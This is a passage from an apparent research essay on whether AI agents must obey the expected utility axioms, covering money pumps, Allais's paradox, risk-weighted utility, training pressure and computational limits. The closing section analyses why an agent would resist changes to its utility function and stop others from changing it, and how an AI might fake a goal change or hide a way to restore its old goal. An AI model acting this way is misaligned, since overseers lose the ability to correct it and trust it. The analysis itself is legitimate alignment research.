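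He also sorts outcomes into classes, where each outcome is comparable to every other outcome in its class and to none outside it. He proves that the choice stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. But this bound doesn't cover every ordinary gap in preferences. The agent can't compare the egg with the album, but it can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and presumably the egg plus a million dollars with the album, so these three outcomes don't divide into such classes.

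Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. He argued that the agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule just "frontloads all the trammelling". He wanted to know what the agent would do, not which plans it would have found acceptable beforehand. Petersen replied that we can tell whether the agent has a preference from which plans it finds acceptable.

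Petersen's theorems show that gaps in an agent's preferences need not leave it worse off. Wentworth's point still matters for predicting an agent that has settled on a plan, because its gaps may then make little difference to what it does. The point therefore matters most to people who hope to train gaps into an AI so that it won't resist being shut down.

### Why the other axioms depend on this dispute

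Gustafsson uses completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom, so those arguments don't work as they stand if his argument for completeness fails. His money pumps against cyclic preferences don't need completeness, so they still work.

But suppose an agent prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup, and has a preferential gap between curry and soup. Its preferences are neither transitive nor cyclic. A trader might offer it soup for its curry, then pasta for the soup and a penny, then curry for the pasta and a penny. If it accepts all three trades, it ends up with curry minus two pennies. An agent that knows the offers in advance can stop at the soup. If it also has a gap between the soup and curry minus two pennies, stopping doesn't go against any of its preferences.

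Gustafsson's argument for Independence also needs completeness to rule out only some violations. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but its preference reverses when each is mixed with the same chance of C. Gustafsson's money pump against this agent doesn't assume completeness. But if mixing in C instead creates a preferential gap, so that the agent neither prefers one mixture nor is indifferent between them, he has to assume completeness to rule that out.

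An agent whose preferences seem incomplete might instead have complete but indeterminate preferences, meaning that there is no fact about which of several complete rankings is its own. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, which philosophers have interpreted in both ways. He argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but may succeed if they can only be indeterminate.

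In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) says that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. The agent with a gap between curry and soup satisfies this condition. Petersen's proofs of invulnerability require nothing stronger, although his limits on trammelling by new outcomes assume transitive preferences. Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them. The agent could therefore fill in its gaps to get such a ranking, but it doesn't have to do so to avoid a sure loss.

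## The case against independence and continuity

An agent with no gaps in its preferences may still not be an expected utility maximiser, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also assumes independence and continuity. Many people violate independence even after someone has explained it to them, and some philosophers think they are right to. Continuity is less disputed, but violating it doesn't seem to guarantee a loss.

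### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Suppose a machine will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. An agent chooses between options A and B and, separately, between options C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
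| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

A is £1 million for certain, and B is a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C is an 11% chance of £1 million, and D is a 10% chance of £5 million.

Many people choose A and D. They avoid B because they might give up a certain fortune and get nothing. With C or D, they will probably get nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

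No utility function fits both choices. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million. An expected utility maximiser prefers A to B only if

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

It prefers D to C only if

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so no amount of curvature in the utility function can explain the pattern.

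The last column of the table shows how the pattern violates independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under independence, the column shouldn't affect the agent's choice, so an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three ways to respond to these preferences. We can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. Savage thought them irrational, while Buchak rejects the theory.

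### How often people choose this way

The pattern depends heavily on how experimenters ask the question. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments. In one, 236 people considered Allais's choices with imaginary prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Of these, 44% chose A and D, while only 7% chose B and C, the opposite pattern, which also violates independence. When another 212 people saw the same gambles broken into three steps, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C.

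How often people show Allais's pattern also depends on the stakes. In one laboratory experiment, 29% of students showed it when the prizes were imaginary millions, but only 7% did when the top prize was about $28 in real money. Across all the experiments with imaginary prizes, Blavatskyy and colleagues found Allais's pattern about three times as often as its opposite, but with real prizes the opposite was slightly more common.

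They also found that the pattern tends to reverse when experimenters change the probabilities. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability away from £1 million and gives ten of them to £5 million and one to nothing. When experimenters divide the 11 points evenly between £5 million and nothing, more people choose B and C than A and D. This makes it doubtful that people have a stable attachment to certainty. But it doesn't answer the objection to independence, because both patterns violate it.

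Some apparent violations may be noise. Yudkowsky's money pump used a related pair of choices, in which the second problem is the first with every chance of winning cut by the same proportion. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the sure million in the first problem and the matching gamble in the second, but people sometimes pick the wrong option. The gambles in the second problem are closer in expected utility, so people will make more mistakes there. If 70% choose correctly in the first problem and 55% in the second, 31.5% (0.70 × 0.45) will show the Allais-like pattern and only 16.5% (0.30 × 0.55) its reverse, even though nobody's real preferences violate independence.

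In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) propose counting a violation only when the majority switches sides between the two problems, a switch that this kind of noise can't cause. Of 143 studies, 78% show the effect on the usual test, while on the stricter test 41% show it and 7% show the reverse. Noise therefore accounts for only some of the evidence.

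### Mistakes or considered choices

Savage changed his answer on reflection, so experimenters have checked whether other people do the same. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen and let them choose again. People still violated the axiom, but the sample was small and the prizes were imaginary. Experimenters later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had violated the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading Allais's argument. The number of violators went from 60 to 61.

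A different design gave results closer to Savage's view. Experimenters described several axioms in the abstract and asked 110 students which ones they wanted applied on their behalf. More than 80% picked each axiom. When the students' later choices between gambles broke an axiom they had picked, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design made the axioms look too good, partly because it listed them alongside nonsensical rules. They offered only plausible axioms, including a close relative of independence, and let everyone revise both their choices between gambles and their views of the axioms. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept the choice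 and rejected the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional.

These experiments don't show that the people who reject the axiom are right. But an artificial agent that made the choices its owner would make on reflection might sometimes have to violate independence.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

In standard economics, an agent avoids fair gambles only because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Buchak thinks this treats two different attitudes as one. Someone who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket may have little use for more money, so a second $50 is worth less than the first. Someone else may value every dollar equally but still care how bad a gamble's worst outcome is. She therefore adds to the agent's utilities and probabilities a function r that represents its attitude to risk.

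To calculate a gamble's risk-weighted expected utility, we list its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The agent is sure of getting at least x₁. Each step up the list then adds the gain in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to any improvement it isn't certain to get. It values a gamble as though the machine would draw twice and give it the worse result, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that a single draw does.

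Let the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5. With r(p) = p², Allais's options are worth:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.985
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.0150

The agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C, which is Allais's pattern. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also choose D over C, but it would choose B, which has an expected utility of 1.04, over A.

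In both problems, the riskier option improves the prize on ten tickets from £1 million to £5 million, which adds 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.005. It also lowers the chance of getting at least £1 million by one percentage point. A drop from 100% to 99% subtracts 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is more than 0.005, while a drop from 11% to 10% subtracts only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the theory as giving each outcome a weight that depends partly on the probability of getting something strictly better. In B, for instance, the 1% chance of nothing has a weight of almost 2%, while the 10% chance of £5 million has a weight of 1%.

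However, even A isn't a sure thing, because the rest of the agent's life is uncertain. An expected utility maximiser can replace that uncertainty with its average and get the same answer. Under Buchak's theory the answer may change, so the agent must consider its whole future. Suppose other events add a normally distributed amount to its utility, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. With r(p) = p², A is then worth about 0.887 and B about 0.894, so the agent chooses B and the pattern disappears. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the pattern returns. For these numbers, then, the theory fits Allais's pattern only if the agent is confident that the rest of its life will matter much less than the million. Buchak (2017) responds to criticism of her treatment of the Allais preferences in *Replies to Commentators*.

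An artificial agent may make thousands of risky choices, and it could behave very differently if it considers them together. Suppose an agent values every pound equally and has r(p) = p². It would refuse a coin toss that wins £299 or loses £100, because 0.75 × (−100) + 0.25 × 299 = −0.25. But a hundred such tosses win £9,950 on average, with a standard deviation of £1,995, and the agent values the package at about £8,800. If it can commit to a plan covering all its choices, it will accept most small favourable gambles, much as an expected utility maximiser would.

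### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg described another challenge to independence in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win £100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win £100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. In each choice, the yellow balls pay the same under both bets, as in Allais's last column.

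Buchak's theory doesn't fit this pattern, because an agent with a single set of probabilities prefers the bet with the higher chance of winning. An agent that considers every possible proportion of black to yellow and assumes the worst for each bet does fit it. This agent prefers red to black because red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while black might have none. It prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because the first has a 2/3 chance, while the second might have only 1/3. Experimenters also test language models for this aversion to unknown probabilities.

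### The sequential argument for independence

The economist Peter Hammond defended independence in the 1980s by considering when an agent makes its choice. Suppose a machine draws one of 100 numbered tickets. If the machine draws any of tickets 12 to 100, the agent gets £1 million. If the machine draws any of tickets 1 to 11, the agent gets its choice of £1 million or a gamble, X, with a 10-in-11 chance of £5 million. The agent might have to choose before the draw, or only after learning that the ticket is one of the first eleven.

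Hammond assumes that the timing of the choice shouldn't matter, because the same choice leads to the same prize on every ticket, and that an agent choosing after the draw should consider only what can still happen. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent prefers B to A exactly when it prefers X to £1 million. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, the same reasoning implies that the agent prefers D to C exactly when it prefers X to £1 million. An agent with Allais's pattern must therefore violate one of the two assumptions.

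*Money-Pump Arguments* adds a loss to this reasoning. Take the agent with r(p) = p², which starts with A, the sure million, and knows that it faces the following tree:

```
Choice 1
├─ pay £1,000 ......... £999,000 for certain
└─ refuse, then the machine draws
   ├─ tickets 12–100 .. £1 million
   └─ tickets 1–11: Choice 2
      ├─ keep ......... £1 million
      └─ swap ......... £5 million on tickets 2–11,
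                        nothing on ticket 1
```

At Choice 2, the agent would swap, because the swap is worth (10/11)² × 1.5 ≈ 1.24 to it and keeping the million is worth 1. Refusing to pay at Choice 1 therefore leads to the same prizes as B, which is worth 0.985. Paying leaves the agent with £999,000, which is worth at least 0.999 if its utility function is concave. So it pays £1,000 to avoid Choice 2, even though it could have kept the whole million, whichever ticket came up, by refusing to pay and then refusing to swap.

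Unlike Yudkowsky's pump with the switch, this one works on an agent that looks ahead, but not if the agent would keep the million at Choice 2. Gustafsson has another pump that works on any agent with Allais's pattern. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent C on heads and B on tails. On heads it would pay £2 to swap C for D, and on tails it would pay £2 to swap B for A. Before the toss, it has a 5% chance of £5 million, a 50% chance of £1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. The agent can see that it will pay £2 for no benefit, so it pays £1 in advance to have the offers withdrawn.

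The same problem arises with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent has a bet on black or yellow. Someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, offer to swap its bet on black for one on red. The agent will want to accept, but planning to accept amounts to holding a bet on red or yellow, which it likes less than the bet it started with. It would therefore pay beforehand to avoid the offer.

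### Keeping to a plan

In the £1,000 tree, the agent pays only because it expects to swap later. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can instead choose its preferred plan at the start and carry it out. Such an agent would refuse to pay, refuse to swap and keep the million.

This means passing up X at Choice 2, even though the agent would take X if it faced that choice on its own. Gustafsson thinks every explanation of this fails. If the agent still prefers X, keeping the million goes against everything it cares about at that moment. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to criticise. And if adopting the plan makes the swap impossible, the agent had an option at Choice 1 that the tree doesn't show, and someone could make that option expensive.

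People can't usually make an option impossible just by deciding against it, but an artificial agent might be able to, for example by handing control to a short program that refuses the swap. Gustafsson's reply is still correct about the original tree, in which no such program is available. But a prediction about real agents depends on which trees they face. If it costs the agent £10 to commit, it loses at most £10 here. If committing is free, it loses nothing, so the risk of a sure loss gives it no reason to adopt independence.

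Commitment has other drawbacks. The agent must decide before the draw, when it may not know what offers are coming. If someone offers the swap unexpectedly, the agent has to work out what it would have planned had it known, and do that. It may also keep to a plan that new information has made foolish, unless the plan says what to do in that case.

Other people will also find the agent harder to predict. Someone who sees it keep the million at Choice 2 might conclude that it always prefers £1 million to X, but on another day it would take X. To predict its choices, they would need to know which plan it had adopted and what other outcomes were possible at the time.

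### Counting forgone risks

The economist Mark Machina offered a different defence, arguing that an agent can reasonably care at Choice 2 about risks that are already over. His best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has chosen her daughter, she gives her daughter the treat and doesn't toss again. This is consistent with her earlier preference for a toss, because her son has already had his chance.

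An agent like this doesn't need to commit itself, because it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes. It avoids the loss because what it wants at Choice 2 depends on how it got there.

We can also include the forgone option in the description of the outcome. Suppose that getting nothing still has a utility of 0, but getting nothing after turning down a sure million has a utility of −5. Then B has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.99, less than A's 1. The expected utilities of C and D are still 0.11 and 0.15, because neither involves turning down a sure million. The agent therefore shows Allais's pattern while maximising expected utility over the new outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for agents that care about what their other options would have brought. In its version of Allais's problem, the usual choices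 violate independence over the prizes alone, but not over outcomes that include the forgone results.

With the other utilities unchanged, the disappointment must be more than four times as bad as the million is good, because the agent has only a 1% chance of suffering it. People may dread regret that much, but a program that felt no regret would need some other reason to treat the disappointing outcome as that bad.

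Gustafsson rejects this defence, as he did for cyclic preferences, because he treats an option that is gone as a sunk cost. The mother's case makes this doubtful as a general rule, since fairness to her son depends on a chance he has already had. His argument is more convincing about money, where the agent gives up something it could still use because of a prize it can no longer get.

An agent that counts forgone risks as part of an outcome also has to keep a record of them. Since each outcome then depends on what else was available, the agent's choices from one set of options are less useful for predicting its choices from another.

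### Paying a penny against ever smaller risks

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity with an agent that prefers two chocolate bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

This agent would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death. It would pay the same penny however small the risk, even one in a trillion. An expected utility maximiser with finite utilities would refuse once the risk was small enough. For example, if it considered death a billion times as bad as losing a penny, it would pay the penny only to remove risks greater than one in a billion.

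Paying the penny isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent might have died if it had refused. By contrast, the agent in the £1,000 tree ended up worse off on every ticket than it could have been without paying. A dominated strategy must be worse in some case and better in none, and paying the penny is better in the case this agent cares about most.

Gustafsson considers the payments "arbitrarily close to pure exploitation", because the trader gets a fixed amount for taking on a vanishingly small risk. He proposes that a rational agent wouldn't make them, though he grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one against sure losses. If the agent thinks death is infinitely worse than losing a chocolate bar, it should presumably also pay any finite amount to remove even the smallest risk of death, which he finds fanatical.

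A trader might still find it hard to take advantage of such an agent. Before paying £100 to remove a tiny risk, the agent would ask whether the trader was lying and whether spending the £100 on something else, such as a smoke alarm, would reduce its risk of death more. It might spend everything it had on staying alive, but it would choose the purchases that reduced that risk most.

### Ranked and infinite values

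Giving death a utility of minus infinity would not represent this agent correctly, because every gamble with any chance of death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. An agent with that utility function would be indifferent between a 1% risk of death and a 50% risk. It would also violate independence, since it would prefer life to death but be indifferent between certain death and a coin toss between life and death.

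Ranked utilities avoid this problem. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that agents can satisfy the other three axioms without continuity if each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent compares expected values of the first item and looks at the second only to break a tie. In the chocolate example, the first item is survival and the second is the number of bars. One bar for certain gives (1, 1). Two bars with a one-in-a-million risk of death give (0.999999, 1.999998), which the agent ranks lower because the first number is lower. Independence still holds, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one changes their expected values in the same way.

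In practice, the second item may hardly ever matter. Nearly everything an agent does, even walking to the shop for chocolate, slightly changes its chance of survival, so exact ties on survival would be rare. The agent would then act almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser that cared only about survival. This is a problem for designers who hope to use ranked utilities to make an agent safe to shut down.

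No finite record of choices can show that an agent violates continuity. If the agent has refused a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for a chocolate bar, we can say death is more than a trillion times as bad to the agent as missing the bar. If it then refuses a smaller risk, we can choose a larger number. Someone who wants only to predict an agent's choices can therefore assume continuity for convenience, provided they don't rely on the predictions for risks much smaller than any in the record.

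The ability to commit to plans makes little difference to an agent with ranked utilities. Because it satisfies independence, it will still want to carry out its best plan after each draw. It could commit to ignoring risks below one in a trillion and save many pennies, but it ranks that plan below continuing to pay.

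## Whether competition and training push agents towards the axioms

Advanced agents won't necessarily obey the axioms, even if violating them risks avoidable losses. Someone has to find the violation and correct it, and the correction has to be worth making.

Developers are the most likely to push agents towards the axioms. They train many versions of a system, keep the ones that perform best, and increasingly use AI to build the next version. If a cycle in an agent's preferences lowers its score during training, versions without the cycle will replace it. The agent may also remove the cycle itself, as Omohundro expected, once it notices that it keeps paying for things it already had.

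But training mostly corrects faults that have caused losses. A shopping agent that has cyclic preferences among pasta, curry and soup, but trains with honest sellers, may never meet a trader who offers them in an order that loses it money. It would then get the same score with or without the cycle, unless its developers added such a trader.

### A pressure that may be weak

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, describes the risk of loss as a force that pushes agents towards coherence. This force can change an agent even if the agent never fully obeys the axioms.

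Roughly four conditions must hold for the force to work without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the fault, which may be difficult if the fault lies in how thousands of preferences fit together. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that the force exists but may often be too weak to matter.

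Suppose an agent will exchange a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, in either direction. It might buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten, losing five blue balls. Grace expects such an agent to settle on a single price, such as twelve. It would then pursue much the same goals as before, but more effectively because it would waste less. She compares the original agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities and spends much of its effort starting and scrapping projects.

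### Whether the agent would see repair as a gain

The third of Grace's conditions may fail. The agent that paid three pennies to get back its own soup may not think it wasted them, though an observer would. At each trade it preferred the new dish to the old one, even after paying a penny, so it could conclude that it had bought three improvements.

The agent also prefers soup to soup minus three pennies, but this is one of four preferences that form a cycle. The agent prefers pasta minus a penny to soup, curry minus two pennies to pasta minus a penny, and soup minus three pennies to curry minus two pennies. It could make its preferences consistent by dropping any one of the four, including the preference for keeping its pennies, and the preferences alone don't determine which one should go.

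Many agents would trust the direct comparison most, because the two outcomes differ only in money. This is an extra assumption about the agent, but a fairly safe one if the agent needs money for other purposes. The agent's developer has a simpler reason to remove the cycle, which is that the developer may be paying the pennies. But a developer who can rewrite an agent's preferences will want them to match the developer's own, and AI Impacts doubts that the developer has a further motive to make them coherent.

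### A board with cyclic preferences

Companies compete hard, yet many of them let a board decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Suppose a board of three is choosing a city for its office, and its members rank the options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Zurich | Lyon | Milan |
| Bob | Lyon | Milan | Zurich |
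| Carol | Milan | Zurich | Lyon |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose Lyon over Milan. Bob and Carol choose Milan over Zurich, and Carol and Alice choose Zurich over Lyon. If the company has an office in Zurich, a letting agent could charge it a small fee to move to Milan, another to move to Lyon and a third to move back to Zurich. Each move would pass by two votes to one.

Critics of the coherence argument use this example to show that competition doesn't always remove such faults. Presumably, rental agents rarely know how a board would vote, and a board that had just moved would refuse to reopen the question. Majority voting also has benefits that may outweigh the risk. Democracies have a similar problem, because successive governments can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

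The comparison with AI is imperfect. Shareholders and voters may accept some inconsistency in exchange for a say in decisions, but a developer building a single agent has no such reason to tolerate it. However, a developer who builds a system out of several agents that vote might unintentionally give it cyclic preferences.

### What obedience saves and what it costs

The critics argue that obeying the axioms has smaller benefits for an agent than it seems to, and larger drawbacks. Obeying them protects an agent from traders who know its preferences, have the goods it wants and intend to exploit it, but such traders may be rare. AI systems may encounter them more often than people do, because anyone with access to a deployed model can ask it the same question thousands of times, and someone who steals a copy can study it in private.

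Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from fraud or force. An agent with consistent preferences can still buy a fake watch, give in to a threat or lose money to someone who understands the stock market better. A trader who can't profit from cycles in the agent's preferences may use one of these methods instead.

Developers could spend the effort needed to remove an agent's cyclic preferences on other problems. Suppose a shopping agent loses £50 a year to traders who exploit these preferences and £5,000 a year to fake shops. If either problem would take a month to fix, its developers should start with the fake shops.

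Removing a cycle can also have a drawback when an agent designs its own successor. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences over dishes builds a successor that shares them, except that it prefers curry to soup. The successor's preferences are transitive, but it will pay a penny to exchange soup for curry, which its maker considers the worse dish. If the maker cares which dish gets eaten, regardless of who chooses it, the repair leads to a trade that the maker considers a loss.

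Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. Some psychologists have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, possibly because a more intelligent agent notices more differences between its options and so has more preferences to keep consistent. Experimenters have begun to measure how reasoning and scale affect the consistency of language models.

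These points weaken the pressure towards the axioms but don't remove it. They suggest that developers and agents will repair faults that are common and cause large losses, and leave many of the others alone. An agent might then act like an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with people but not in every situation we could invent.

### When the best choice is too hard to find

Computation may be the largest obstacle to following the axioms. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue that in many, if not most, situations neither people nor machines can do the calculations needed to maximise expected utility. They compare two problems that look almost the same.

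In both problems, an investor chooses three of ten securities, each of which will pay either a dollar or nothing. In the first, chance decides which ones pay. The investor gets 30 signals about each security, and each signal is right 70% of the time. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of signals, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the investor only has to count the good signals for each security. If a security was equally likely to pay or not at the start, then after 18 good signals and 12 bad ones the odds that it will pay are (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1.

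In the second problem, each security corresponds to an item that a hiker could pack, and pays a dollar if the item belongs to the most valuable load weighing no more than 265. The items have these values and weights:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

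An obvious method packs the items with the most value per unit of weight first. It selects items 1 to 5, which have a total value of 322, and leaves 42 units of capacity unused because the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best load is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and have a total value of 375.

The second problem involves no chance, but the investor still doesn't know which securities will pay until someone finds the best load. A computer can easily check all 1,024 combinations of ten items, but each extra item doubles the number, so 60 items have more than a billion billion combinations. The problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no program can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items.

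Bossaerts and colleagues overstate how many comparisons it takes to rank bundles of goods. Ten goods can make 1,024 bundles, which form 523,776 pairs, so ranking them all takes at most that many comparisons, and finding the best one takes 1,023. They suggest that the ranking could take 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. Ranking bundles is still difficult in practice, because an American supermarket sells more than 40,000 different products.

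In an experiment with packing problems of 10 to 12 items, about 77% of participants found the best load when the obvious method worked. About 7% did in the hardest cases, although participants put more effort into harder problems.

### What approximation can rescue

Friedman and Savage's defence, that people only behave as if they calculated expected utilities, doesn't solve this problem. An agent that always makes the choice with the highest expected utility must have some way of finding it. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) considers five ways an agent might do so and rejects them all as general solutions.

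They find no evidence that any physical process can get round NP-hardness. Unconscious calculation in a neural network is still calculation, so the same limits apply. Evolution or long learning might have stored the answers in advance, but an agent meets too many new situations for that. An agent that uses rules of thumb gives different answers in some cases, so the original theory no longer describes it. For many problems, finding an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the best is as hard as finding the best.

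The packing problem is an exception to the last point. Programs can find a load within 1% of the best value in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items. But even approximating the probabilities in a large network of connected events is NP-hard. Whether an agent can come close to maximising expected utility therefore depends on the decisions it faces. An agent that comes close may still be inconsistent, because small errors could make its preferences cycle among options of nearly equal value.

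A more promising approach is to limit the range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues compare the agent to a bird that flies well in normal winds but not in an exceptional storm. An agent might make the best choice in the situations it usually meets, because those happen to be easy, and a worse one elsewhere. If training covers only the usual situations, tests that resemble the training won't reveal these worse choices.

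An agent can also describe the world in less detail. The walker with the umbrella only has to consider rain and dry weather. If the walker also considered 30 other yes-or-no facts, there would be over two billion states. Leaving those facts out makes the calculation easy, but the walker may miss something that matters, such as a strong wind.

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) proves that if an agent's choices satisfy the expected utility axioms and are feasible to compute, the agent behaves as though it were using some form of choice bracketing, which means making decisions separately instead of together. In an extreme case, an agent that values every item on its own would never buy a left glove, because one glove is useless. Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can better achieve its own objective by using rules of thumb that look irrational to an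 observer. Competition could therefore favour agents that violate the axioms.

### The best program for the machine

If no agent can always take the best action, we need another ideal. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* begins with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to maximise expected utility at every instant and so leaves no time for calculation. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking, so a chess program could meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

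The agent could instead choose how long to think about each decision, but working out the best amount of thinking also takes time and may be harder than the original decision.

Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs instead of single actions. Let M be a machine, E the environment it works in, and V(l, M, E) the value of what happens when program l runs on M in E. The bounded-optimal program is

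l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, for which V(l, M, E) is highest.

Every machine with a finite set of programs has at least one such program, so this standard, unlike perfect rationality, can always be met. The paper constructs optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as its example. It also defines a looser standard, which a program meets if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well as the best program would on a machine slower by some constant factor.

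The value V reflects the preferences of whoever is judging the programs. The best program doesn't have to contain a utility function or even choose as if it had one. It might use a quick rule that occasionally produces a cycle, if checking for cycles would slow it down enough to reduce V by more than the cycles do.

Finding the best program may itself be intractable. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, studied theories that evolution gave people minds that decide quickly, for instance with simple rules or specialised modules. They proved that adapting such a mind to its environment is NP-hard, even if its actions only have to be good enough on average. A classical maximiser is easy to find, because a short program can describe an exhaustive search, but that program would take far too long to run.

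Training is also a search for a good program, so these results give some reason to doubt that it will reliably find the best one. But they concern the worst case, and developers have trained very capable systems without solving every possible case. Training may still produce agents that satisfy the axioms, but we can't assume it will just because satisfying them would be useful.

### Why an agent would protect its utility function

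In the coherence argument, an agent's utility function is usually treated as fixed, even if the agent can rewrite the rest of itself. Omohundro's reason for this was that an agent has to judge any change to its utility function by the one it has now. An agent that wants only paperclips would refuse to change itself to want thumbtacks, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips. It would also try to stop anyone else from making the change.

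He allowed three exceptions. The agent might care about the form of its own utility function, or storing the function might use up substantial resources. It might also gain from letting other agents see that it has changed its utility function. For example, an agent that adds a desire for revenge may deter attackers, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the third exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They argue that in some environments intelligence will affect an agent's goals, because a more intelligent agent will see more reasons to change them.

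One of their examples is a game in which an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. To add some numbers, suppose the AI can make ten paperclips if Alice is nice and three if she is mean, and giving the reward leaves it with two fewer. Alice will be nice only if she expects the reward. Once she has been nice, the AI gets ten paperclips by breaking its promise and eight by keeping it, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI makes three.

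Now suppose the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing five paperclips. Breaking the promise is then worth five to the AI, and keeping the promise is worth eight. Alice can trust the AI, so she is nice, and the AI makes eight paperclips. So the change was good even by the old utility function.

Such a change is worthwhile only if the AI expects it to produce more of what it originally wanted, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change. The last condition may be hard to meet, because the AI could fake the change or hide a mechanism that would later restore its old goal. The AI might also get the same benefit from a reputation for honesty or from a contract that courts can enforce.

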